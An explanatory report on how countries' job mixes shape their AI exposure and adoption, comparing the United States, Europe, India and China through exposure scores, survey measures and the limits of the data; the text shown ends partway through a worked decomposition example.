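# How national occupational structures shape AI adoption speed and strategic advantage

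## The claim that a country's jobs decide what it gains from AI

Countries differ greatly in the jobs their people do. In the United States, about 61% of workers have white-collar jobs as managers, professionals, technicians or clerical staff. In India the share is 14%. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives both figures, using employment counts that the UN's International Labour Organization collects from national statistical offices.

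Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content on request, works mainly on text, code and data. Businesses use AI to summarize information, write, analyze data, translate, deal with customers and develop software, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Most of that is desk work, and a chatbot can't do physical work such as pouring concrete.

Together, these facts suggest that a country's jobs decide what it gains from AI. A country with many office jobs would have a lot of work for AI to do and would adopt it quickly, while a country with mostly farm and construction jobs would gain less. Some people also expect these gains to shift the balance between major powers, above all in favor of the United States over China. Others agree that jobs matter but expect China to benefit, because it is the world's largest manufacturing country and its government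 wants AI in the factories. Each view combines several separate claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

### The terms

A country's occupational structure, or job mix, is the share of its workers in each kind of job. A country where one worker in three is a farmer and one in fifty is a bookkeeper has a different job mix from a country where those shares are swapped, even if both are equally rich.

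A job's exposure is how far current AI could do or speed up its tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. A bookkeeper's job is highly exposed even if the bookkeeper has never used a chatbot, while a roofer's is not. National exposure is the average across all of a country's jobs, weighted by how many people hold each one. Suppose office jobs have an invented score of 0.5 and farm jobs 0.1. A country with 60% office workers and 40% farmers averages 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. With 15% office workers and 85% farmers, the average drops to 0.16. Each job has the same score in both countries, so the whole difference comes from the job mix. Murugan and colleagues, who calculate national exposure this way, warn that it is not a forecast of adoption, wages or job losses.

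Adoption is the share of workers or firms that use AI at all, and the figure depends heavily on which of the two a survey counts. If five of a company's 1,000 employees use a chatbot, a survey of firms counts the company as an adopter, while a survey of its workers puts adoption at 0.5 percent.

Intensity of use is how much of their work adopters do with AI. An accountant who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula once a month is at the low end. The telecommunications company ZTE is near the high end, with more than 80 AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) at its plant in Nanjing. *Economic Watch* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the agents decide which box goes to which point on the production line, and that one of them rearranges the warehouse overnight for the next day's orders. A survey that only records whether people use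 AI would count the accountant and ZTE's warehouse manager the same way.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy over time, and it covers both adoption and intensity. Electric motors first appeared in a few factories, then in most of them, and gradually replaced steam engines within each factory. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) studied two centuries of such cases and separated how long a technology takes to reach a country from how heavily the country uses it after that.

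A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, is useful in most industries and leads people to invent other things around it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that many inventions raise productivity growth, but only until everyone has them. The light bulb is one example. Because a general-purpose technology keeps leading to new inventions, a country that uses it well can go on gaining for decades. Researchers at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, argue in *Is generative AI a general purpose technology* (2025) that generative AI appears to be one.

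### Having the tool and making it pay

Adoption means only that somebody uses the tool, while useful adoption means that a firm produces more, or better, for the same cost. The World Bank reports, for example, that an AI tool in Nigeria kept recommending far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on medical data from high-income countries. Any clinic using it would count as an adopter, even though it would be paying for tests its patients didn't need.

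A mold factory in the Chinese city of Qingdao got further, using AI to write the instructions for machines that make precision molds, according to another issue of Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). Before the system could work, a team of 80 people spent a year collecting, cleaning and standardizing technical drawings. When the factory switched it on in July, one part came out 0.2 millimeters oversized because the system had used only the 3D drawing, without comparing it with the flat plan. Engineers then added an automatic check. The factory's director now puts the savings at more than 3 million yuan (about $447,000) a year.

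In July the factory had adopted AI but was making a part that didn't fit. The savings reported later should be treated with some care, because the figure is the director's own and reaches the public through a state news agency. If those 80 people worked full time and cost a modest 60,000 yuan each, preparing the data cost 4.8 million yuan, more than the first year's savings. The investment may still be a good one, especially as other moldmakers now use the system. But it takes years of accounts to know that, and most surveys ask only whether a firm uses AI.

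### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the claim that job mix decides who gains from AI, and which powers gain on their rivals, runs like this:

1. Countries have different job mixes, so the amount of work AI could help with differs between them.
2. Where there is more such work, workers and firms adopt AI faster.
3. Clerical, state-owned and manufacturing employment each speed up, slow down or hollow out adoption in their own way.
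4. Faster and more useful adoption raises national output.
5. The differences in output are large enough, and last long enough, to change the relative power of states.

Each step depends on the ones above it. If each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, which is fairly generous, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about one in three. Even if a step fails, the United States or China might pull ahead for reasons other than its job mix, such as better AI companies or cheaper electricity.

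The usual measures of AI exposure capture differences in countries' job mixes, but they give a bookkeeper in Ohio and a bookkeeper in Odisha the same score. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) argue in *Disruption without Dividend?* that workers in developing countries do less of the analytical work generative AI helps with, even when they hold the same job title. If so, the gap in exposure between rich and poor countries is wider than their job mixes suggest. The gap could also close if AI became good at physical work, because welders and warehouse staff would then be exposed too. Comparing the United States and China is difficult for a more basic reason. Murugan and colleagues have no exposure estimate for China because the international statistics lack the detailed job counts.

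Exposure to AI doesn't always lead to adoption, because a firm full of bookkeepers may have slow internet, untidy records or a boss who isn't interested. Rich countries also tend to have both more offices and better internet, so wealth, rather than the job mix, might explain their higher adoption. Economists therefore look for the composition effect, which is the part of a gap in adoption between two countries that comes from having different workers and firms, rather than from similar ones behaving differently. If bookkeepers everywhere used AI equally often, a country with more bookkeepers would have more adopters, and that would be a composition effect. If bookkeepers in one country used it twice as often as bookkeepers in another, the job mix couldn't explain that difference in use. The claim holds only if the composition effect is a large part of the gap, however different the countries'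 jobs are.

The three kinds of employment in the third step complicate the argument because each can have opposing effects. Clerical work is office support such as data entry, bookkeeping, customer enquiries and secretarial work. AI can do much of this work in place of the worker (automation) and help the worker with other parts (augmentation). Automation gives employers a strong reason to adopt AI quickly, but it also gives clerks a reason to resist and governments a reason to worry about unemployment.

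State-owned employment, meaning jobs in companies the state owns or controls, raises a different problem. An order from above can get AI into such companies quickly without giving managers any reason to use it well. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* describes a public sector with very secure jobs, many paper records and a habit of secrecy, and finds similar habits in some state-owned firms. A former organizer of the Communist Youth League told the newsletter that by the end of 2025 they were using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, to write more than 80% of their speeches and readouts. That is impressively heavy use, but it is hard to see what the country gained from it. The League is a party body rather than a company, but a state-owned firm that had to show its ministry it was using AI could easily do the same.

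The two camps on the United States and China disagree most about manufacturing. Generative AI has few uses on an assembly line, so a large factory workforce should slow adoption. Industrial AI, which means AI used in physical production for jobs such as visual inspection, process control and robot guidance, has many uses there, and its usefulness depends little on how many staff work at desks. If industrial AI turns out to be worth little, the prediction rests on desk work alone and the case for China loses its main support. If hollow adoption is common, a country could rank first in every adoption survey and gain almost nothing from AI.

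Useful adoption in individual firms doesn't necessarily raise national output. A clerk who finishes the monthly report an hour early adds to output only if the hour goes into other work, or if the firm can do the same work with fewer people and the people it no longer needs find jobs elsewhere. The usual precedent is the spread of computers. American firms invested more in computers and software than European firms did. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that American firms also adopted them faster and more effectively, and got larger productivity gains as a result. This is a good precedent for the link between adoption and output, but it doesn't show how much of the American lead came from speed and how much from effectiveness, and AI could be adopted quickly without being adopted effectively.

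The last step is about strategic advantage, a lasting gain in one state's economic or military power relative to a rival's. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose book the bank UBS summarizes, argues that national power depends more on spreading a general-purpose technology than on inventing it. Even on that view, the gain from spreading AI must be both relative and lasting. If AI made the American and Chinese economies each 5% larger, their relative size would not change. If one country reached the same level of use three years after the other, the first would have been ahead for three years, which may or may not be enough to matter.

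### Who expects which country to gain

The case for the United States rests mostly on desk work. Goldman Sachs' *What advanced AI means for China's economic outlook* summarizes research from early 2025 in which the bank's economists expect a smaller eventual boost to China's economy, because a higher share of its jobs are physical and AI can automate less of its work. They also expect China to adopt AI sooner than they had thought, because of DeepSeek. They became more optimistic about China's speed and slightly less optimistic about its eventual gains, so quoting only one half of the forecast is misleading.

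Those who think China has the advantage tend to start from its factories. Angela Huyue Zhang (2026), a legal scholar, argues that China's chronic excess industrial capacity has made hardware cheap and sped up adoption, and that this matters more as AI moves off screens and into cars, drones and machines. In TIME's *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future*, Campbell (2026) thinks China's bet on real-world use may prove decisive. Chinese state media make the same case. Xinhua presents the Qingdao mold factory as evidence that China has no shortage of practical work for AI. Several Americans agree, mainly as critics of their own country's priorities. Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and the analyst Selina Xu say that American companies are distracted by artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at almost any mental task, while China focuses on applications.

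The other half of the case for China is that the state is pushing adoption. Its AI Plus initiative aims for 70% adoption across key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but a firm can count toward these targets without producing more. Scanlon (2026), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* that the government also fears unemployment and unrest, and may slow AI down where it visibly puts people out of work.

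Richard Gray and Michael Gary doubt that China is ahead on diffusion. In *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), they note that surveys comparing the two countries give conflicting results, depending on who is surveyed and what counts as use. They give China a clear lead in factory robots and the United States a clear lead in cloud computing, the rented computing power through which many firms get their AI. Which lead is worth more depends on whether AI's biggest gains come in offices or on factory floors, and people who look at jobs disagree over much the same question.

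## How job mix differs between countries, and what it exposes to AI

What a country can gain from AI depends partly on how many of its people work where AI helps most, whether that is in offices or on factory floors. Murugan and colleagues used job counts from the International Labour Organization (ILO) to score the AI exposure of 141 countries on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table lists the scores for five large economies and some facts about their jobs. The white-collar and skilled farm shares come from the same ILO counts, most of which date from 2024 or 2025. China has no score, and its shares are the labor ministry's 2024 figures, as cited by ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk also made the two estimates of jobs that need physical presence.

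| Country | Exposure score | Job mix |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.333 | Mostly services, but a much larger share of workers in manufacturing than in the US |
| United Kingdom | 0.329 | Mostly services, with few farm or factory jobs |
| United States | 0.323 | 61% white-collar; 0.4% skilled farm workers; about 47% in jobs that need physical presence |
| Japan | 0.316 | Many office workers, and a larger share in manufacturing than in the US |
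| India | 0.217 | 14% white-collar; 35% skilled farm workers |
| China | None | 22.2% in agriculture, 29% in industry, 49% in services; about 72% in jobs that need physical presence |

The four rich countries' exposure scores are within 0.017 of one another, while India's is 0.106 below that of the United States, a gap about six times as wide. Germany scores higher than the United States despite its many factories. Exposure based on job mix therefore differs between rich and poor countries but hardly varies among rich ones. Scores this close are unlikely to explain a gap in AI use between the United States and Germany.

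None of these figures shows how many people work for the state. ChinaTalk reports that China has no official count, and that some experts put the number on some kind of government-funded payroll at around 50 million. That is just under 7% of the 750.64 million people employed in China at the end of 2020, according to the labor ministry bulletin cited in *China records over 750m employed in 2020* (Sun, 2021). But 7% is a poor measure of state-owned employment, because a government-funded payroll covers civil servants and teachers, while a state-owned steelmaker can pay its staff from its own revenue. ChinaTalk also reports that firms with at least some state ownership hold more than half of the capital of all Chinese firms, but this doesn't give their share of jobs, because refineries and power stations need a lot of capital and few workers.

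### The accountant in the steel mill

The Chinese shares in the table are by sector and the American and Indian ones are by occupation, which makes them harder to compare. For its 2020 census, the Statistics Bureau of Japan (2022) defined a person's industry as the main business of their workplace, and their occupation as the kind of work they did there during the census week.

In figures by sector, an accountant at a steel mill is a manufacturing worker, like the person running the furnace, but in figures by occupation they are a professional, like an accountant at a bank. What AI can do for the accountant depends almost entirely on the occupation, since a steel mill's invoices look much like any other company's. A cleaner at the bank is a financial services worker by sector, but a chatbot can't do a cleaner's job.

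The mix of jobs within a sector matters a lot when the sector is large. Two steel mills might each employ 1,000 people, one with 100 at desks and the other with 400 because it designs its own alloys, sells directly to carmakers and writes its own software. If desk jobs score 0.5 for AI exposure and shop-floor jobs 0.2 (invented numbers), the first mill averages 0.23 and the second 0.32. That difference is nearly as wide as the real gap between India and the United States, yet both mills add 1,000 workers to the manufacturing total. Desk jobs inside manufacturing firms are probably part of the reason Germany scores so high.

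For the same reason, knowing that 29% of Chinese workers are in industry isn't enough to tell how exposed they are to AI, which depends on how many of them are accountants, engineers and buyers.

The farming figures for India and China are also not directly comparable. India's 35% covers only skilled farm workers, because the international classification of occupations, ISCO-08, groups farm laborers with cleaners and refuse collectors under elementary jobs. China's 22.2% covers everyone in the agricultural sector. Comparing the two figures therefore understates the difference between the countries.

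### Why global studies leave China out

The ILO has no job counts for China, Canada or Saudi Arabia broken down into about 40 occupational groups, such as "business and administration professionals".

*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek et al.) covers 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's workers, but it omits China, which makes a very large difference to its global picture. Its data include 99% of workers in lower-middle-income countries but only 31% of those in upper-middle-income countries, the group that includes China. Its averages for upper-middle-income countries therefore describe places like Brazil, Mexico and Thailand.

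The National Bureau of Statistics of China's plan for the 2020 census, *第七次全国人口普查方案*, required census takers to record people's industry and occupation. One household in ten received a long form with detailed questions about economic activity. China also has a regular labor force survey, which began in 2005 and has covered every prefecture-level city each month since 2016, according to *中国细分行业的就业核算研究*, a study of how to count employment by detailed industry.

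The same study describes large holes in the other official employment figures, which come from employers and registration records:

- Employers in towns and cities, other than private firms, file regular reports, and these are detailed by industry.
- For private firms and the self-employed, the figures cover only people whose businesses are registered, and the government publishes them for just seven broad sectors.
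- For rural workers, it publishes no breakdown by industry at all.

China also classifies jobs differently. Its official dictionary lists 1,636 detailed occupations in 8 large categories, while ISCO-08 lists 436 in 10. Researchers would have to match the two lists job by job before comparing Chinese figures with Indian ones. Murugan and colleagues suggest that other researchers fill the gap using Chinese surveys, and say they didn't do so themselves in order to keep their analysis simple.

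ChinaTalk took a rougher approach and estimated how many jobs need a person to be physically present. Its writers argue that this is a better guide to AI exposure than the usual divisions by sector or between blue-collar and white-collar work. A travel agent and a tour guide are both service workers, for example, but only the travel agent's job is done mostly on a screen.

For China, ChinaTalk started from a Chinese research center's count of more than 400 million blue-collar workers, including couriers and ride-hailing drivers, or 53% of the workforce. The count excludes farming, so ChinaTalk added the 22% of workers in agriculture, which gave a range of 70 to 75%, and settled on about 72%. For the United States, it added up three groups of occupations in the official 2024 statistics, which total 37%: services (16%), construction and natural resources (9%), and production, transport and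 moving goods (12%). Adding shop-floor retail staff, whom the American statistics group with office workers, raises the total to between 45 and 50%, and ChinaTalk uses 47%.

ChinaTalk calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it has weak points. The Chinese total mixes a count by type of work with a count by sector, so an agronomist who spends the day at a computer is counted as a physical worker. The American total leaves out nurses, who have to be present. Still, the gap between the two countries is 25 points, and it would be 15 even if each total were off by five points in the direction that narrows it, so it's hard to believe that the order is wrong.

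Hou and Chen compare three Chinese censuses in *21 世纪初期中国人口就业状况及其变化* (on how employment changed in the early 21st century) and report that 22.8% of employed people in 2020 had at least a junior college education. If 28% of Chinese jobs don't need physical presence, as ChinaTalk's estimate implies, there are roughly as many desk jobs as workers with the usual qualifications for them. The job mix is also changing slowly. Agriculture's share of employment fell only from 23.6% in 2020 to 22.2% in 2024.

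### Calculating national exposure

As a formula, the weighted average behind these scores is:

national exposure = Σ (share of workers in an occupation × exposure score of that occupation)

The Σ means that you work out the product for each occupation and add them all up.

The scores come from *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), a study done for the ILO with a Polish research institute. ISCO-08 doesn't break occupations down into detailed tasks, so the researchers used a Polish list of nearly 30,000 tasks. A group of 1,640 workers judged how far generative AI could automate 2,861 of them, and experts reviewed the answers. The researchers then trained a model on the results to score the remaining tasks. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, so the score for bookkeepers in India is based on the tasks of bookkeepers in Poland.

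Working through 40 groups by hand would be tedious, but two groups turn out to be enough for a good approximation. Murugan and colleagues fitted a straight line through their 141 countries, and found that a country's score rises by 0.00242 for each extra percentage point of white-collar workers. Burundi shows where the line starts. Its white-collar share is 3.1% and its score is 0.144, which is 0.047 below the line, so a country with no white-collar workers at all would be expected to score about 0.183. In effect, the line treats every white-collar job as scoring 0.425 and every other job as scoring 0.183. With those two numbers, the calculation looks like this:

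- **United States:** 0.61 × 0.425 + 0.39 × 0.183 = 0.331
- **India:** 0.14 × 0.425 + 0.86 × 0.183 = 0.217

The calculation with all the groups gives 0.323 for the United States and 0.217 for India, so the shortcut slightly overestimates the US figure and matches the Indian one.

If AI improved only at office work, and the average white-collar score rose from 0.425 to 0.6, the American score would go up to 0.437 and the Indian score only to 0.241. The gap between them would grow from 0.114 to 0.196. As long as AI improves mainly at desk work, differences in job mix matter more each year.

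Luxembourg has the highest exposure score, at 0.37, and Burundi has the lowest, at 0.144. Luxembourg has an unusually large finance industry, and two groups of business and administration staff account for 38.7% of its total exposure. In Burundi, 69.3% of the total comes from subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers, who have very low individual scores but make up a very large share of workers.

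Murugan and colleagues report that the white-collar share explains 91% of the variation between countries in average AI exposure. Much of this is arithmetic, because office occupations have the highest exposure scores, so a country with more office workers is almost bound to have a higher average. The white-collar share still works well as shorthand for exposure, and better than income, which explains 77%. Counting sales workers as white-collar raises the share's figure to 96%.

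The country ranking doesn't depend much on who scored the jobs. Murugan and colleagues repeated the calculation with two other sets of scores, based on American job descriptions, and the order of countries barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.99 (1 would mean an identical order). The comparison doesn't test the assumption that a job is the same everywhere, because all three sets of scores share it.

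Counting workers also ignores differences in pay. White-collar workers are 14% of India's workforce but earn 30.4% of its wages, while in the United States they are 61% of the workforce and earn 74.2%. If the simplified calculation uses shares of wages instead of shares of workers, the American score rises to 0.363 and the Indian one to 0.257. The gap hardly changes, but India appears to have more work that AI could do. But the average white-collar wage in India is less than a quarter of the American one, even after adjusting for lower prices, so a firm that saves an hour of office work there saves much less money.

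Exposure also differs within countries. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with reliable figures, mostly because more of them work in offices and shops. India is one of the exceptions, with an exposure score of 0.200 for women and 0.224 for men, because Indian women work more in farming and household businesses.

### The same job title, different work

An accountant at a tiny Chinese business does its books, while one at a listed company has quite different tasks. Yicai's *China's Labor Market in AI Era* (2026), a ShanghaiTech University report on Chinese job ads, uses this example to argue that an average for an occupation can mislead even within one country. The differences could be larger between countries, and two groups of researchers have tried to measure them.

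Gmyrek and colleagues base their finding about analytical work on skills surveys in 46 countries. The surveys asked workers how often they use a computer, read reports, do long stretches of physical work, or face problems that take at least 30 minutes to solve. Among jobs with similar exposure scores, those in rich countries involved more computer use, analysis and dealing with people, while those in middle-income countries involved more manual work.

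When each country's exposure was recalculated from the tasks its workers reported, Japan and Singapore moved up the ranking, and Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka dropped a long way. Exposure also followed national income more closely than before.

This may overstate the difference. The surveys in poorer countries date from 2012 to 2016, when fewer people used computers at work, while many of the surveys in richer countries are more recent. In the poorer countries, the researchers also estimated most of the task measures from answers about computer use, because many people had skipped other questions (38% on average for those about reading). Computer use rises with income, so measures based on it will tend to rise with income too. The researchers acknowledge that the surveys' dates and design explain part of the gap, but they think a real difference remains.

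The assumption that jobs are the same across countries holds up better among those that are fairly well off. Gmyrek and colleagues had more detailed job codes for seven such countries: Belgium, Chile, Czechia, France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The link between exposure and tasks looked quite similar in all seven. Polish workers in the least exposed jobs used computers less than Belgian ones, but the difference shrank as exposure rose. Chile differed most noticeably, with more personal contact in jobs of every kind. It is therefore much safer to assume that an American bookkeeper does the same work as a German one than as a Ghanaian one.

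Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, went further and calculated exposure for individual workers. They began with an American index that links ten AI abilities, such as image recognition and translation, to the human abilities each occupation needs. They then chose 18 survey questions to stand in for those human abilities, such as how often someone writes code or does heavy physical work. For American occupations, the new scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the original index, so the questions are a good substitute. They used the answers to score workers in 53 countries and estimated scores for 55 more countries.

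If every occupation has its American score everywhere, estimated AI exposure in the least developed countries is about 0.5 US standard deviations below that in the United States. This unit is based on how widely scores vary among American workers. When the scores use what workers actually do, the gap widens to 0.8.

Lewandowski and colleagues also divided the differences between countries into two parts. Differences in tasks within occupations account for 78% of the variation, and differences in job mix for 31%. The two overlap, so a correction of minus 9% brings the total to 100%. In a separate calculation with more factors, the largest was how many people use computers at work, which accounted for 24 to 45% of the variation, depending on the method. Job mix accounted for about 19%, and education and skills for 17%.

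These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem against the claim that job mix decides what a country gains, because they leave out skilled farm workers. The surveys in poorer countries covered only towns and cities, so the researchers excluded these workers from every country's figures. Farming is the biggest difference in job mix between rich and poor countries, and excluding it removes 35% of India's workers and 73% of Mozambique's, but almost nobody in the United States. The 78% therefore describes only differences between non-farm workers. Including farmers would give job mix a larger share, though nobody can tell from these surveys how much larger.

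Murugan and colleagues offer another defense of using a single score per job. Their 40 groups are so broad that lawyers and musicians share one, so the differences between occupations within a group may be larger than the differences between, say, Indian and American lawyers. If so, better job counts would improve the ranking more than better task data. That may well be true for rich countries, but it's less convincing for the poorest, given how far Ghana and Laos fell when researchers looked at tasks.

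A country can become more exposed to AI without changing its job mix. Lewandowski and colleagues compared 13 rich countries in the early or mid-2010s and the early 2020s, and found that exposure rose in all but Hungary. Most of the increase came from people in the same occupations doing different work, more of it on computers. Changes in job mix played only a small part, mainly in Italy and Spain. Conversely, if a poor country added many clerks who work on paper, its white-collar share would rise but its exposure to AI would rise little.

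### Where China would rank

Two research teams have measured exposure in China directly. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models at work in China's labor market*, gave the official descriptions of 1,606 Chinese occupations to the American language model GPT-4 and two Chinese ones, GLM and InternLM. Each model rated whether a worker with a ChatGPT-like tool could do the job in half the time at the same quality. Each model rated every occupation eight times because its answers can vary.

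Teachers, finance professionals and people in publishing and the press scored highest. To move from occupations to industries, Chen and colleagues used a 2016 survey that recorded both for each worker, as the steel mill example requires. Education and culture had high exposure scores, and farming, mining, manufacturing and construction had the lowest. Chinese manufacturing therefore scores low even with its accountants included.

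These scores don't show where China would fall in a world ranking. The average score across occupations depends heavily on the model, at 0.44 from GLM, 0.24 from GPT-4 and 0.18 from InternLM, and it gives a rare occupation the same weight as one with millions of workers. The models also didn't agree closely on individual occupations, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.29. They agreed better on broader groups, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with those of human experts. The scores are therefore useful for showing that teachers are more exposed than miners, but much less useful for comparing China with India.

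The ShanghaiTech team worked from job ads instead. Its database, C-O*NET, is named after the US government's O*NET database of occupations. The team collected 743 million ads from 2022 to April 2026, or 116 million after removing duplicates. It listed 65,200 skills and duties from these ads, and a language model scored how far AI could do each one. Of about 40 million online vacancies between January and April 2026, 33.2% were highly exposed to AI.

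The 33.2% is close to the roughly 32% of jobs that Gmyrek and colleagues class as exposed in high-income countries, but this doesn't mean that China is as exposed as Europe. The two teams set their thresholds differently, and online ads describe the jobs that firms are filling through websites, not the jobs that people have. They miss people who farm their family's land, for example, and the ShanghaiTech researchers warn that their ads underrepresent blue-collar work and smaller places. The 33.2% suggests that the part of China's labor market that hires online looks much more like a rich country's than the whole does.

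The line that Murugan and colleagues fitted gives another estimate for China. If 28% of Chinese jobs are white-collar, the simplified calculation gives 0.28 × 0.425 + 0.72 × 0.183 = 0.251. That is probably a bit low, because the 28% counts only jobs that don't need physical presence, a narrower category than white-collar jobs. In the United States, 53% of jobs don't need physical presence and 61% are white-collar. Adding the same eight points to China's share gives 36%, and a score of 0.270.

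China would then score between 0.25 and 0.27, around the middle of the 141 countries and close to Thailand (0.250), Mexico (0.264) and Turkey (0.265). It would be well above India but 0.05 to 0.07 below the United States. The estimate combines a back-of-the-envelope figure with a line that is off by nearly 0.05 for some countries, so it can't show whether China ranks above or below Mexico, but only a very large error would put China level with the United States.

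Accounting for the tasks people do probably lowers China's exposure further. Lewandowski and colleagues have unusual data on Chinese workers, from surveys of city residents in 2016 and 2023 that they adjusted to match the country's overall job mix. They report that 58% of Chinese workers use a computer at work, against 75% of Americans. Closing that difference would raise China's exposure by 0.10 units, which they say is 15% of the gap between the two countries. This implies a total gap of about 0.67 units, compared with about 0.8 between low-income and high-income countries. Since these figures leave out skilled farm workers, the gap across the whole workforce is presumably wider.

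A country with a smaller share of jobs exposed to AI can still have more of them in total. If 28% of China's roughly 750 million workers have jobs that don't need physical presence, that is about 210 million people, more than the United States employs in all occupations. A Chinese company selling accounting software with AI built in has a larger potential market at home than an American one, even though a smaller share of Chinese workers need it.

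## How much of the gap in AI adoption job mix explains

American and German jobs are almost equally exposed to AI, but American workers use it noticeably more. Economists need to know the size of that gap to work out how much of it comes from job mix, and the size is hard to measure. Published adoption rates from 2025 range from 7% to 78% for American firms alone.

### Asking workers, asking firms and counting chats

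The simplest way to measure adoption is to ask workers. Bick and colleagues give people a short definition of generative AI, with examples such as ChatGPT, and ask whether they use it for their job. They modeled the question on one the US government asked workers about computers between 1984 and 2003. Workers know their own work well, but they can only report AI they notice. Someone who reads the AI summary above a list of search results may well answer no, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

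Governments mostly measure AI adoption by surveying firms. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, coordinates a yearly survey that covered 157,000 firms with at least ten employees in 2025. The US Census Bureau draws on about 1.2 million employers of all sizes and surveys a sixth of them every two weeks. Both publish the share of firms that use AI, so a bakery with 12 staff counts as much as a carmaker with 100,000. The person who fills in the form may also not know whether the marketing department uses AI.

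A third source is AI companies' chat logs, which cover many countries at once and record what people did rather than what they remember doing. But each company sees only its own customers, and it has to guess from the text whether a chat was for work and what job the person has. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Work Does Generative AI Do* that measures built on chat logs put too many chats under generic activities that dozens of occupations share.

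The table shows the results for each question. All the figures come from Bick and colleagues, who took the last row from a survey of senior executives by Ivan Yotzov and others.

| Who answers | What counts as use | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Using generative AI for their job, early 2026 | 43% | 32% (average of six countries) |
| Firms | Using AI to produce goods or services, early 2025 | 7% | 4% (EU) |
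| Firms | Using AI for any business purpose, 2025 | 17% (November) | 20% (EU, early in the year) |
| Senior executives | Their firm using AI for any business purpose | 78% | 65% (Germany) |

The United States leads in three rows but trails in the third row, because the American and European surveys use different questions about "any purpose."

### Why European firms use AI five times more for any purpose than for production

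Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in producing goods or services in the past two weeks. Eurostat asks about eight technologies, from text analysis to autonomous robots, and counts a firm as an adopter if it uses any of them for any business purpose. It also asks what the firm uses AI for. In 2025, 20% of EU firms used at least one of the technologies, but only about 4% used AI in production.

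*Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick and colleagues, St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that, of the EU firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales, 31% for organizing business processes, 23% for accounting and only about 21% for production. Firms could name more than one use. AI use for any purpose is therefore about five times as common among EU firms as AI use in production.

A furniture maker that writes its product descriptions with a chatbot but makes chairs as before would answer yes to the European question and no to the old American one. So the factor of five is also evidence about job mix. Firms of all kinds use AI mainly for desk work, as the example of the accountant in the steel mill would lead you to expect.

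In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its survey wording to "any of its business functions", and the measured adoption rate rose from about 10% to 17%, though few firms can have changed their behavior in those weeks. Bick and colleagues had projected 34% by applying the European relationship between production and any-purpose use to the American production rate from early 2025. They suspect that a list of eight technologies reminds people of more uses than one general question does. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as Eurostat does, barely narrows the difference.

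The 78% figure from executives is probably too high. About 30% of the American firms in that survey have at least 100 employees, compared with roughly 2% of all American firms. The executives also answered a question about their own use of AI just before one about their firm's use.

These problems also explain part of the gap between adoption rates for American firms and workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts adoption in late 2025 at about 18% of firms but 41% of workers. Some workers surely use AI without their employers' knowledge. But in Europe, where surveys ask firms a broader question, Bick and colleagues find that adoption among workers is only about 4 percentage points higher than among firms. The two measures also rank countries in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.99 across the five EU countries in Bick and colleagues' own survey and 0.73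 across the 33 countries in Eurostat's. A ranking of countries is therefore safer to trust than any single adoption rate.

### The gap between the United States and Europe

Bick and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by asking workers the same questions at the same time in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. The first wave, in May and June 2025, had about 5,000 respondents per country, and the second, in January and February 2026, had about 3,000.

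The respondents came from a commercial online panel, whose members may be unusually comfortable with technology. The team weighted the answers to match each country's workforce. Their U.S. figures for ChatGPT use are also close to those from a survey that selects people by postal address and includes some without internet access.

In the 2026 wave, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their job, compared with an average of 32% in the six European countries, which ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom. The relative gap in time spent using AI is wider. Americans spent 5.2% of all their working hours using it, about twice the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. Between the two waves, adoption rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States and by 1.1 points or less in Germany, France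 and Italy, so the gap with those three grew.

Eurostat also surveys households, and its adoption rates for workers differ from these by 9.9 points in Germany and 12.5 points in Italy. The Italian difference is larger than the average gap between the United States and Europe. Bick and colleagues think Eurostat's Italian figure is too low, because an earlier Italian survey found more people using AI. The American lead is very likely real, since American workers also lead on hours and American firms on production, but the size of that lead over any one European country is much less certain.

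### Splitting the gap in two

The same kinds of people use AI in all seven countries. In every country, more than half of workers in computer and mathematical jobs use it, compared with fewer than 27% of those in personal services. The share using AI is 25 percentage points higher among university graduates than among other workers, and 14 points higher among workers aged 45 or younger than among older ones. Workers in large workplaces use it more than workers in small ones.

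Some of the gap should therefore be a composition effect, the result of having different workers and firms. Economists use a method called the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to separate this effect from the rest. It is easiest to follow with two kinds of job and some invented numbers:

1. Take the American usage rates. Say that 60% of desk workers use AI, and 20% of everyone else.
2. Apply them to the American job mix. If 60% of Americans work at desks, adoption is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44%.
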